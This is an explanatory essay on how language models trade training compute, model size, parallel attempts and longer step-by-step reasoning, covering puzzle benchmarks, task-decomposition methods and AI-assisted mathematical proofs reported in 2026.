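*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given increase in training replaces in the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks, with up to eight layers, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and varied how much they searched.

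On the largest board, ten times as much training compute made up for a roughly 15-fold cut in test-time compute. At that rate, it would take about 200 times as much training compute to replace a search that uses 500 times as much compute as evaluating the position once. More training can't reduce test-time compute any further, because the network has to evaluate the position at least once.

Training a program more so that it needs less computing per move saves computing overall only if the program plays enough moves. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of computing and each move takes one. Ten times as much training adds 9,000 units and saves 14/15 of a unit per move, so the savings exceed the extra training after about 9,600 moves.

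Jones had expected an improvement in play to take much less computing at test time than in training. The difference is probably because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Larger boards made the game harder, and each one-step increase in width multiplied the computing needed to learn perfect play by about seven, or by more than 100,000 from the smallest board to the largest.

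*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength grows with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. This does not show that search can substitute for training compute at the same rate in those games, let alone in language.

### Small models against larger ones

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison between giving a language model extra computing to answer a question and using a larger model. On high-school competition maths, a version of Google's PaLM 2 used the extra computing either to revise its answer several times in a row or to search through possible solutions, with a second network scoring individual steps. The larger model was about 14 times the size and answered only once.

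The larger model costs more to train and more to run, so the small one can use the savings on extra work per question. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one can spend k times its usual computing per question, where

k = M + 3 × (D<sub>train</sub> / D<sub>use</sub>) × (M − 1)

Here D<sub>train</sub> is the number of tokens in the training text and D<sub>use</sub> is the number the model is expected to write in use before any extra work. The first term comes from the savings on running the model and the second from the savings on training. The 3 appears because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and writing takes about two. With M = 14, the formula gives:

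| Tokens written per training token | Computing the small model can use per question |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times its usual amount |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, or when the models would not be used much. The larger model tended to do better on hard questions and under heavy use. On the hardest questions, extra computation barely helped the small model.

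The comparison favoured the small model in some ways. Snell and colleagues had specially trained it to revise its answers. They also didn't count the 2,048 attempts per question used to estimate how hard each question was, and they gave the larger model no extra attempts.

Extra attempts do little for the hardest questions. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on every question would solve 65% of them within ten attempts. If it instead succeeds 20% of the time on half of the questions and never on the rest, its average is still 10%, but ten attempts solve only 45%, and no number of attempts can solve more than half. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially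 more computing.

Developers who expect to use many attempts can plan for this when they train a model. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters and found that the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more text than this rule suggests. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same computing. However, the paper counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, and in practice a right attempt is useful only if there is a way to identify it.

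### What extra attempts buy in 2026

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models by price instead of by number of operations. It gave five cheap reasoning models up to four times the token budget of a single answer and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. A single answer to a maths or programming problem could contain more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning, so the test measured what more attempts and revisions add to a long chain of thought.

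The best of the cheap models overall was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table gives its best score with extra computing and the average cost per task:

| Task | Flash, one answer | Flash, extra computing | Opus 5.5, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77% ($0.051) | 87% ($0.176) | 95% ($0.103) |
| Programming | 99% ($0.013) | 99% ($0.027) | 93% ($0.028) |
| Tasks in everyday apps | 49% ($0.020) | 51% ($0.020) | 93% ($0.097) |
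| Command-line tasks | 10% ($0.307) | 10% ($0.363) | 43% ($1.930) |

In maths, writing three answers and choosing among them made Flash more expensive than Opus, and it still solved fewer problems. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, about half as much, Flash would be slightly cheaper. In programming, Flash matched Opus, the stronger model, without extra attempts. Opus's score also rose to 99% when the researchers supplied a missing software library. Prices depend on more than computing, so these figures don't give an exchange rate like Jones's.

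Choosing a correct program was often harder than writing one. Across the five models, at least one of three programs was correct in 457 of 500 cases, but when the models chose among their own programs, they submitted a correct one only 376 times. Many of these failures occurred because a model returned no usable choice, and submitting the first program in those cases would have brought the total to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most examples given with the problem raised it to 453.

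Extra attempts are less useful when actions have lasting effects, as they do in the app and command-line tasks. The models could compare several plans but carry out only one, and none of the methods raised the average score on either kind of task. When Flash reviewed its work every two steps, it completed 55 of the 160 app tasks, down from 78.

### One long chain or many short ones

Separate attempts add no sequential steps. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed two kinds of graph to show how much this can matter.

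The first consists of two separate paths with L points each. The model gets all the links in random order, along with the starting point of one path and the far ends of both, and has to decide which far end the starting point leads to.

Their analysis assumes that each written step reveals only the neighbours of one point. Following the path then takes L − 1 steps and always gives the right answer. With (L − 2)/2 steps or fewer, a model is right exactly half the time, because it has not examined some stretch of the paths, and swapping the two far ends beyond that stretch would change the answer without changing anything the model has seen. For paths of 20 points, 19 steps are enough and nine are no better than chance. In tests on reasoning models, voting among chains that were too short did not help either.

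A short chain fails here partly because it cannot reach the other end. In the bridge graph, even a chain longer than the shortest path will probably fail. The graph is a row of junctions, each connected to the next by a short route and a long one. The model can't tell which is which until it has followed them, so it will take the long route at some junctions and probably run out of steps before the end.

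Suppose there are d such pairs of routes, with short routes of l links and long ones of 2l, so the shortest path has l × d links. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove, for any δ between 0 and 1, that:

- one chain of 2(1 + δ)ld steps can succeed with probability at least 1 − e<sup>−δ²d/2</sup>
- a chain of at most 1.5(1 − δ)ld steps succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + e<sup>−3δ²d/4</sup>

With 100 pairs, short routes of three links and δ = 0.3, a chain of 780 steps is right at least 98.9% of the time, while a chain of 315 steps is right at most 50.12%, even though the shortest path has only 300 links. To be right two-thirds of the time, a majority vote would need at least 34,000 of these shorter chains. With 200 pairs, it would need about 25 billion.

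The proof of this exponential gap applies to a simplified model that makes one lookup per step, not directly to transformers. For transformers, Mirtaheri and colleagues prove only that a vote among polynomially many chains of fixed length is not enough, assuming TC0 circuits cannot decide whether two points are connected. A deep network may also be able to look more than one link ahead per token. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, for example, the distance covered doubles every two layers.

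Small trained models behaved much as the simplified model predicts. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained transformers with four layers on graphs with five pairs of routes and some dead ends. One learned from complete searches, including the wrong turns, and found a valid route every time. Another learned only from shortest paths and never found a valid route. To succeed, it would have had to guess correctly at every junction. The probability of that is 1 in 768, so it would need about 2,300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

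Three open models with 32 billion parameters also needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than chance on a smaller graph, though they used many of those tokens to describe their approach. Below that length, extra attempts hardly helped. Once the chains were longer, adding attempts took less computing to improve results further than lengthening the chains did.

On ordinary problems, the choice between longer reasoning and more attempts depends partly on whether tokens or time are scarcer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that one longer chain used fewer tokens than voting among several attempts to reach the same accuracy on maths problems. But voting could be up to 1.6 times faster, because the attempts ran at the same time. Yang and colleagues cite two studies in which chains beyond a certain length did worse than parallel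 attempts with the same number of tokens.

### Where written steps help little or hurt

Many questions do not need a long chain of thought. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared direct answers with chains of thought for 14 models on 20 sets of questions. The chains helped mainly with maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1's answer to a recall question was often settled before the model wrote anything.

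Reasoning can also make a model miss a pattern it might otherwise have noticed. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues asked models to work out the altered rules of games from short records of play. In the chess version, one piece might slide any distance in a straight line and then move one square diagonally. On one altered rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were right less than 25% of the time. On ordinary rules, most models were right more than 90% of the time.

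In one poker example, a hidden rule let certain hands of prime numbers beat three of a kind. GPT-4o's answer suggested that prime numbers might be involved. After more than two minutes of reasoning, o3 answered that the hand with more distinct ranks wins.

Jin and colleagues describe how such errors could build up with the equation

e<sub>k</sub> = (1 − γα) × e<sub>k−1</sub> − γε

Here e<sub>k</sub> is the error after step k, γ is how much the step changes the model's answer, α is how relevant the step is to the real question, and ε is random error in carrying out the step. With γ = 0.5, a fully relevant step (α = 1) halves the existing error, while a misleading one (α = −0.5) increases it by a quarter. They conclude that error falls up to an optimal number of steps and then rises. But if γ, α and the typical size of ε stayed the same, the average error would level off instead of rising.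 The predicted rise therefore depends on an extra term for how much the steps vary in relevance.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion. GPT-4o was one of the models tested and also judged the answers. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found a related weakness in reasoning models. They were almost perfect when everyday reasoning agreed with textbook logic, but matched everyday reasoning much less well when the two differed. Some of the answers that didn't match may still be correct as formal logic.

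### Which resource can replace which

Few of these comparisons separate parallel from sequential computation. A larger or more expensive model may be wider, deeper or better trained, and any of these could explain why it needs fewer steps or attempts. The bridge graph comparison comes closest to separating the two, and it found parallel attempts to be a very poor substitute for a longer chain.

| Type of task | What can replace what |
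|---|---|
| Board games | More training, especially on the results of search, can replace much of the search during play |
| Maths problems a model sometimes solves | Revisions or extra attempts can replace a larger model, though not always at a lower price |
| Maths problems a model almost never solves | Extra attempts are a poor substitute for a stronger model |
| Programming with example tests | Extra attempts can make up for a weaker model, because the tests help to pick a correct program |
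| Long chains of dependent steps | Extra attempts cannot practically replace a chain that is too short |
| Tasks with lasting actions | Comparing plans and reviewing work have not replaced a stronger model |
| Recalling facts | Written steps rarely make up for knowledge the model lacks |
| Working out hidden rules | Longer reasoning may lower accuracy, but differences in model size blur the evidence |

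## Does dividing long tasks help, and who should do the dividing?

A longer chain of thought lets a model take more steps that depend on earlier ones, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Dividing a long task can improve those odds if it makes the steps more reliable or stops one mistake from ruining the rest.

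### Small gains and long tasks

The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where p is the accuracy per step. For an even chance of success, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The last improvement would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to a score on single steps, yet it allows tasks ten times as long.

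The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves. To test real models, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and then one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total and reply with the new total, without any written reasoning. Nearly all the models got the first total right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, including smaller ones that were nearly perfect on the first turn.

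The models also became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with replies containing a chosen share of errors, then checked whether the next total was right given the one before it. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier replies were correct. The more errors the earlier replies contained, the more new errors the models made. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

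Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply did not have this problem, even when every earlier reply was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get answers right rather than to continue a pattern, or because they no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting old turns also helped a model that did not reason before replying. A fresh run that receives only the current state therefore has an advantage over one long run, as long as that state is correct.

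Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers each model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could handle more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If each step failed independently, that would mean one error in about 540 steps for Gemini (99.8% accuracy per step) and one in about 9,800 for GPT-5 (99.99%).

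Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so a network could in principle learn to do it without writing out steps. But voting among direct answers helped Gemma 3 12B only slightly, even when it used as many tokens as written reasoning would.

### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple drew a more pessimistic conclusion from how models fail on longer tasks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that can grow while their rules stay the same:

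- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** make n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a row with one empty space. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
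- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

One study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. On small puzzles, the models that did not reason did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early, then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, reasoning clearly helped, and correct solutions tended to appear late in the reasoning text. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero.

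Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

On the Tower of Hanoi, though, a sudden collapse is also what ordinary errors would produce, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
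|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

A model that makes each move with 99% accuracy would solve most five-disk puzzles and hardly any with eight disks, without getting any worse at moving a disk. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that they could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as c grew, as expected if small random errors accumulate.

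This may also explain Apple's most surprising result. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers had expected following a method to be much easier than finding one. But if the models already knew the method and were making mistakes carrying it out, telling them the method would not help.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results. With 12 disks, Claude made its first mistake before move 50, but with 10 it got past move 100 without one. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move in both cases.

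### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) argues that the larger Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out, and that this limit was stated in the models' replies. (The first author is Anthropic's model Claude Opus.) The same models could write a program to generate the moves when asked for that instead of the moves themselves.

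Output limits can explain why models fail on the largest puzzles, but probably not why they start failing at smaller sizes. If a move takes about ten tokens, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens and the 12-disk solution about 41,000. A single list of moves would not exceed the 64,000-token limit until 13 disks. A model that went through the moves several times in its reasoning would reach the limit sooner, but the models were already failing at eight disks.

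*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) removed the limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth without finishing.

The criticism of River Crossing was more damaging. In all of Apple's larger puzzles the boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing these impossible puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, and Gemini solved some with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work, so the length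 of the solution was not the main difficulty.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the puzzle even with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, so impossible puzzles do not explain that failure. Shojaee and colleagues think models may have seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

Newer models still fail on large enough puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested several models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. They expected the accuracy of a model that was following an algorithm to decline gradually, so they take the abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching. That inference is weak, at least for the Tower of Hanoi, because a constant error rate would also cause an abrupt drop.

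*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two frontier models also broke down on problems with very long chains of steps when they had no tools. Letting them write and run code largely prevented the breakdown, because the model only has to describe the steps correctly once and the computer carries them out.

### One call per move

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose every move. MAKER called the model at least three times for each move. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

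The calls for each move voted, and voting continued until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)<sup>k</sup>)

The chance of getting all s moves right is then P<sup>s</sup>. A model that is 99.9% accurate on each move has almost no chance of getting a million moves right with one vote per move. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%, so Meyerson and colleagues used three. Even a model with only 90% accuracy would succeed 98% of the time with a lead of eight. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

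Simon's watchmaker Hora used small parts to limit the damage from an interruption. In MAKER, dividing a task into small parts also makes mistakes easier to outvote. At 99% accuracy per move, a call that made 100 moves would get all of them right only 37% of the time, and votes on much longer sequences of moves would almost never agree.

Voting also works only if different calls don't keep making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since either could be a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were right only around 90% of the time, compared with about 99.9% for shorter ones. Discarding these replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

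MAKER used extra attempts to make the sequential steps reliable, not to replace them. Votes on the same move could run in parallel, but each move had to wait for the one before. Dividing the task did reduce the need for a larger model. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would complete the task for thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered.

### What the designers had to supply

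Meyerson and colleagues did most of the problem-solving before the first call to the model. They decided what counted as a step, put a strategy that works for any even number of disks in the prompt, and chose what each call would pass to the next. They also wrote the software that read and compared the replies. They estimated the model's accuracy beforehand on a sample of moves with known answers.

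This left the model to apply a known rule to one position at a time. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do that, but they wanted to test whether a language model can carry out a very long task. Their result gives little evidence about whether the model could have found the strategy or the steps. In a preliminary version, models proposed ways to split a problem in two and voted on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying long numbers. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems cannot be divided into steps this small, or would take too much computing to divide.

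### Steps that go wrong every time

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used one call per move on Checker Jumping and also included the strategy in the prompt. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once, but the errors were concentrated on a few moves. With 12 or more checkers on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on some.

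Voting lowers accuracy on such moves. If each vote is right 40% of the time and only one wrong answer competes, the right answer wins 23% of the time when a three-vote lead is required and 2% when a ten-vote lead is required.

The models usually failed by choosing the right move but then writing the new row with one checker too many or too few in a long block of the same colour. Hanoi disks are numbered, which makes it harder to lose one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test this.

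Instead, they had the model look ahead when the votes on a move disagreed. The model generates the next eight moves from the current position and also from the one before it, and the method takes a vote on what these runs give for the disputed move. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers per side, which take 195 moves. With one move per call, it could not reliably solve puzzles with more than 11 per side. Looking ahead used about seven million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves.

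GPT-5.2 did better on the harder puzzles when it chose how many moves to make in each call than when it made one move per call. In one case, it got a difficult move right half the time when the call started at that move, but every time when the call started two moves earlier. Different models also had trouble with different moves. A division that suits one model may therefore be too fine for another or break the task in the wrong places, and designers may not be able to tell in advance.

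### Letting the model divide the problem

Researchers have gradually handed more of the dividing to the model. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early method, in which the model breaks a hard question into simpler ones, then answers them in order, building up to the original. To find how many tins of paint a room needs, it might work out the area of the walls, then how much one tin covers, and then the number of tins. With this method, models solved problems harder than the examples in their prompts and did better than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. But people still had to write examples of how to divide a problem.

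*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) uses the same general examples for every task, including kinds of task the examples do not cover. The model also specifies which parts depend on which. In the paint example, the size of the walls and the coverage of a tin are independent, so they can be worked out in parallel. The model chooses the parts, but people still prescribe the overall procedure of splitting the problem, solving the parts and merging the results.

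*DISC* (Light, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to set the size of the steps while the model works, rather than in advance. The algorithm divides difficult stretches more finely and makes more attempts at them. This did better on maths and programming tests than dividing every solution into tokens, sentences or single steps. It fits Pushkin and Abbé's finding that most moves needed no help and a few needed a lot.

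All three methods change how a model works when it answers, but ordinary training may not have prepared it to divide problems well. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model both to split a problem into subproblems and to use their solutions to solve the original. On competition-level problems, this model beat a chain-of-thought model with comparable training by 8.6% when each had one try, and by 6.3% when a problem counted as solved if any of 32 tries was right.

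Both models worked in steps, so this compares two ways of dividing a problem and does not test whether dividing is better than answering directly. Parallel work does not explain the gain either, because the model solved the subproblems one after another.

*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) focuses on programming problems that a model almost never solves, where extra attempts do little good. It trains the model to divide a program into functions whose different versions can be recombined. Suppose a program needs four functions and the model writes each one correctly 10% of the time. If it writes ten whole programs, the chance that at least one is correct is about 0.1%. If it writes ten versions of each function, which is about the same amount of code, they can be combined into 10,000 programs, and the chance that at least one is correct is 18%.

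That calculation assumes the model has divided the program sensibly and that tests can pick out the correct version. On two programming benchmarks, the method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning once both methods could use more than 100,000 tokens per problem. Decugis and colleagues tested models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and much larger models may gain less.

### The bitter lesson

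In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argued that the most effective methods in AI have been general ones that use ever more computing power. Researchers keep trying to build in their own knowledge instead, and Sutton wrote that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run. Solving a problem step by step is how we think we think, so one might expect scale to make it unnecessary.

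The evidence supports Sutton's case against dividing tasks by hand. Using a separate model call for each move worked for the Tower of Hanoi but failed on Checker Jumping, and GPT-5.2 did better when it chose how to divide the moves itself. GPT-5 looked up and added more than 2,000 numbers in one reply, without anyone dividing the work into separate calls.

But that result depended on written reasoning. Without it, Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers, despite having a trillion parameters. In notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen identifies search and learning as the general methods that work best. Search also adds sequential steps, and AlphaGo Zero played far better with search than without it.

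In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks summarizes Sutton as claiming that using more computation and less built-in knowledge always wins. A model that learns where to divide a problem is consistent with that claim. Sutton's argument therefore counts against people choosing the steps in advance, but not against using steps.

But if people already know a good way to divide a task, as they do for the Tower of Hanoi, making a model rediscover it wastes computation. The learned methods also keep some human design, since people decided that the model should split a problem and merge the results, or that a program should consist of separate functions. By Sutton's argument, these formats should also lose their advantage as models learn to organise their own reasoning. The 8.6% lead over chain of thought is evidence against this for now, but it comes from one training method and would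 be more convincing if it held in much larger models.

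## What does the need for steps mean for what large models can do?

The limits of a single pass matter less if a model can make up for them by writing out intermediate steps. In 2025, people still disagreed about whether language models could do this well enough to solve very hard problems.

### The argument that models are too wide

*Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the models are "Too Wide". Its author says that language models become about as smart as a shrimp once a problem departs from familiar patterns. In the discussion of the essay, the author argues that solving a deep problem means exploring an exponentially large space of possibilities. A single pass doesn't do this, and a chain of thought barely does. Only training explores on a large scale, as when AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Go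 was also easier than most important problems because a computer can simulate it, and progress on one deep problem may not help with the next.

The author accepts that any architecture would work at a large enough scale, but expects that scale to be out of reach for current designs. On this view, deep thinking needs new architectures and was more than ten years away at the time of writing.

One reply in the discussion is that a model can use its chain of thought to make progress it can't make in a single pass, and that this is probably enough if the model is sufficiently trained to use it. If it isn't enough, companies will notice the bottleneck and invest in recurrent designs, which carry results forward inside the network.

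Both sides agree that one pass is too shallow, but they disagree about whether written steps can adequately replace depth and how much search a hard problem requires. Theory supports the reply on the first point, since a fixed-depth transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve any problem in P. But this result doesn't establish whether a trained model will find the right steps with a practical amount of computation. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are better evidence on that question.

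### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, because in them a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's staff launched groups of agents, copies of a model that can run code and look things up. Agents could message others in their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others looked for a case where it doesn't.

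Staff also gave the system easier problems. One was a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents answered it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool Codex to collect each group's best ideas and share them.

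The group that found the proof had received these shared ideas and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

Much of the work within each stage ran in parallel, but the stages ran one after another. The agents could not use the Euler solution until it existed, and Codex could not combine ideas that the groups had not yet had. People made the largest divisions in the work by choosing which versions of the problem and which easier problems to use, and when to share results. OpenAI's account leaves open how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves.

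The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages, or about 48,000 tokens for each message. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 13 million tokens, roughly as much text as 100 novels. One agent writing at the same speed would have needed a century to produce the total. Parallel work therefore saved a great deal of time by running many long chains of reasoning at once, but the long chains were still needed.

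The result set off a dispute over credit, which Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes. The dispute matters here because the "too wide" essay says that language models mostly reuse ideas from their training data. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already solved another version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says its agents did not see their unpublished work. It can't rule out that data derived from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

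### Proofs with less detail about the search

Two other results from November 2026 came with less information about how the systems worked. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones, measured by how often they read the input, at answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running instances of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. PSI then gave the system related open problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice.

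The later improvements built on a finished proof, so at least that part of the work was sequential. But during the first three days, several instances could have worked on different parts of the proof, or each could have tried to prove the whole thing, and the time taken is consistent with both.

The proofs that VP ≠ VNP have a similar gap. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof and wrote the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later, according to the Quanta Magazine column *Transformation*.

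Anthropic's finished proof does divide the problem into two cases, according to Computational Complexity. One uses the rank of a matrix, the number of its rows that are independent of each other. The other uses diagonalization, an old technique that builds something guaranteed to differ from every item on a list. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's proof seems to use similar techniques, with a kind of compression followed by diagonalization.

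But the order of steps in a finished proof doesn't reliably show how anyone found it. Mathematicians often discover the last step first and then work out how to reach it. We can't tell from a proof in two cases whether two groups of agents worked on one case each or a single chain of thought produced both.

### A shared plan for Fermat's Last Theorem

The best account of how agents divided a large proof comes from 2026, when Claude agents translated an existing human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. They worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, according to Anthropic. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents wrote about six billion tokens in all, or roughly 200,000 for each.

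The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work.

The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and the links between them. The agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. They could also search descriptions of existing theorems to avoid proving the same thing twice. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, but they occasionally set priorities, such as by asking for a particular theorem soon.

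The graph served a whole team of agents the way the whiteboard does in Levy and colleagues' comparison. It stored results that no single agent could retain, and adding more agents would not have replaced it.

Formal proofs are also unusually well suited to parallel work. To use a theorem, an agent needs only its statement, so one agent can prove theorem B from theorem A while another is still proving A. Hora's assistants couldn't join parts that didn't exist yet. But someone has to know which statements are worth proving. Here the agents could follow a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, which already contained the main steps. In new research, finding the main steps may be most of the work, and each step may depend on how the last attempt turned out.

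### How the two arguments have held up

The forecast that deep thinking was more than a decade away now looks wrong. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them in their titles and abstracts. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Models with almost no ability outside familiar patterns could not have contributed much to that.

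Public models have contributed too. Aaronson describes a new method that finds the network with the lowest total weight connecting a set of points, in time proportional to the size of the input and without random choices. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. The paper's human authors say that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with minimal help from them.

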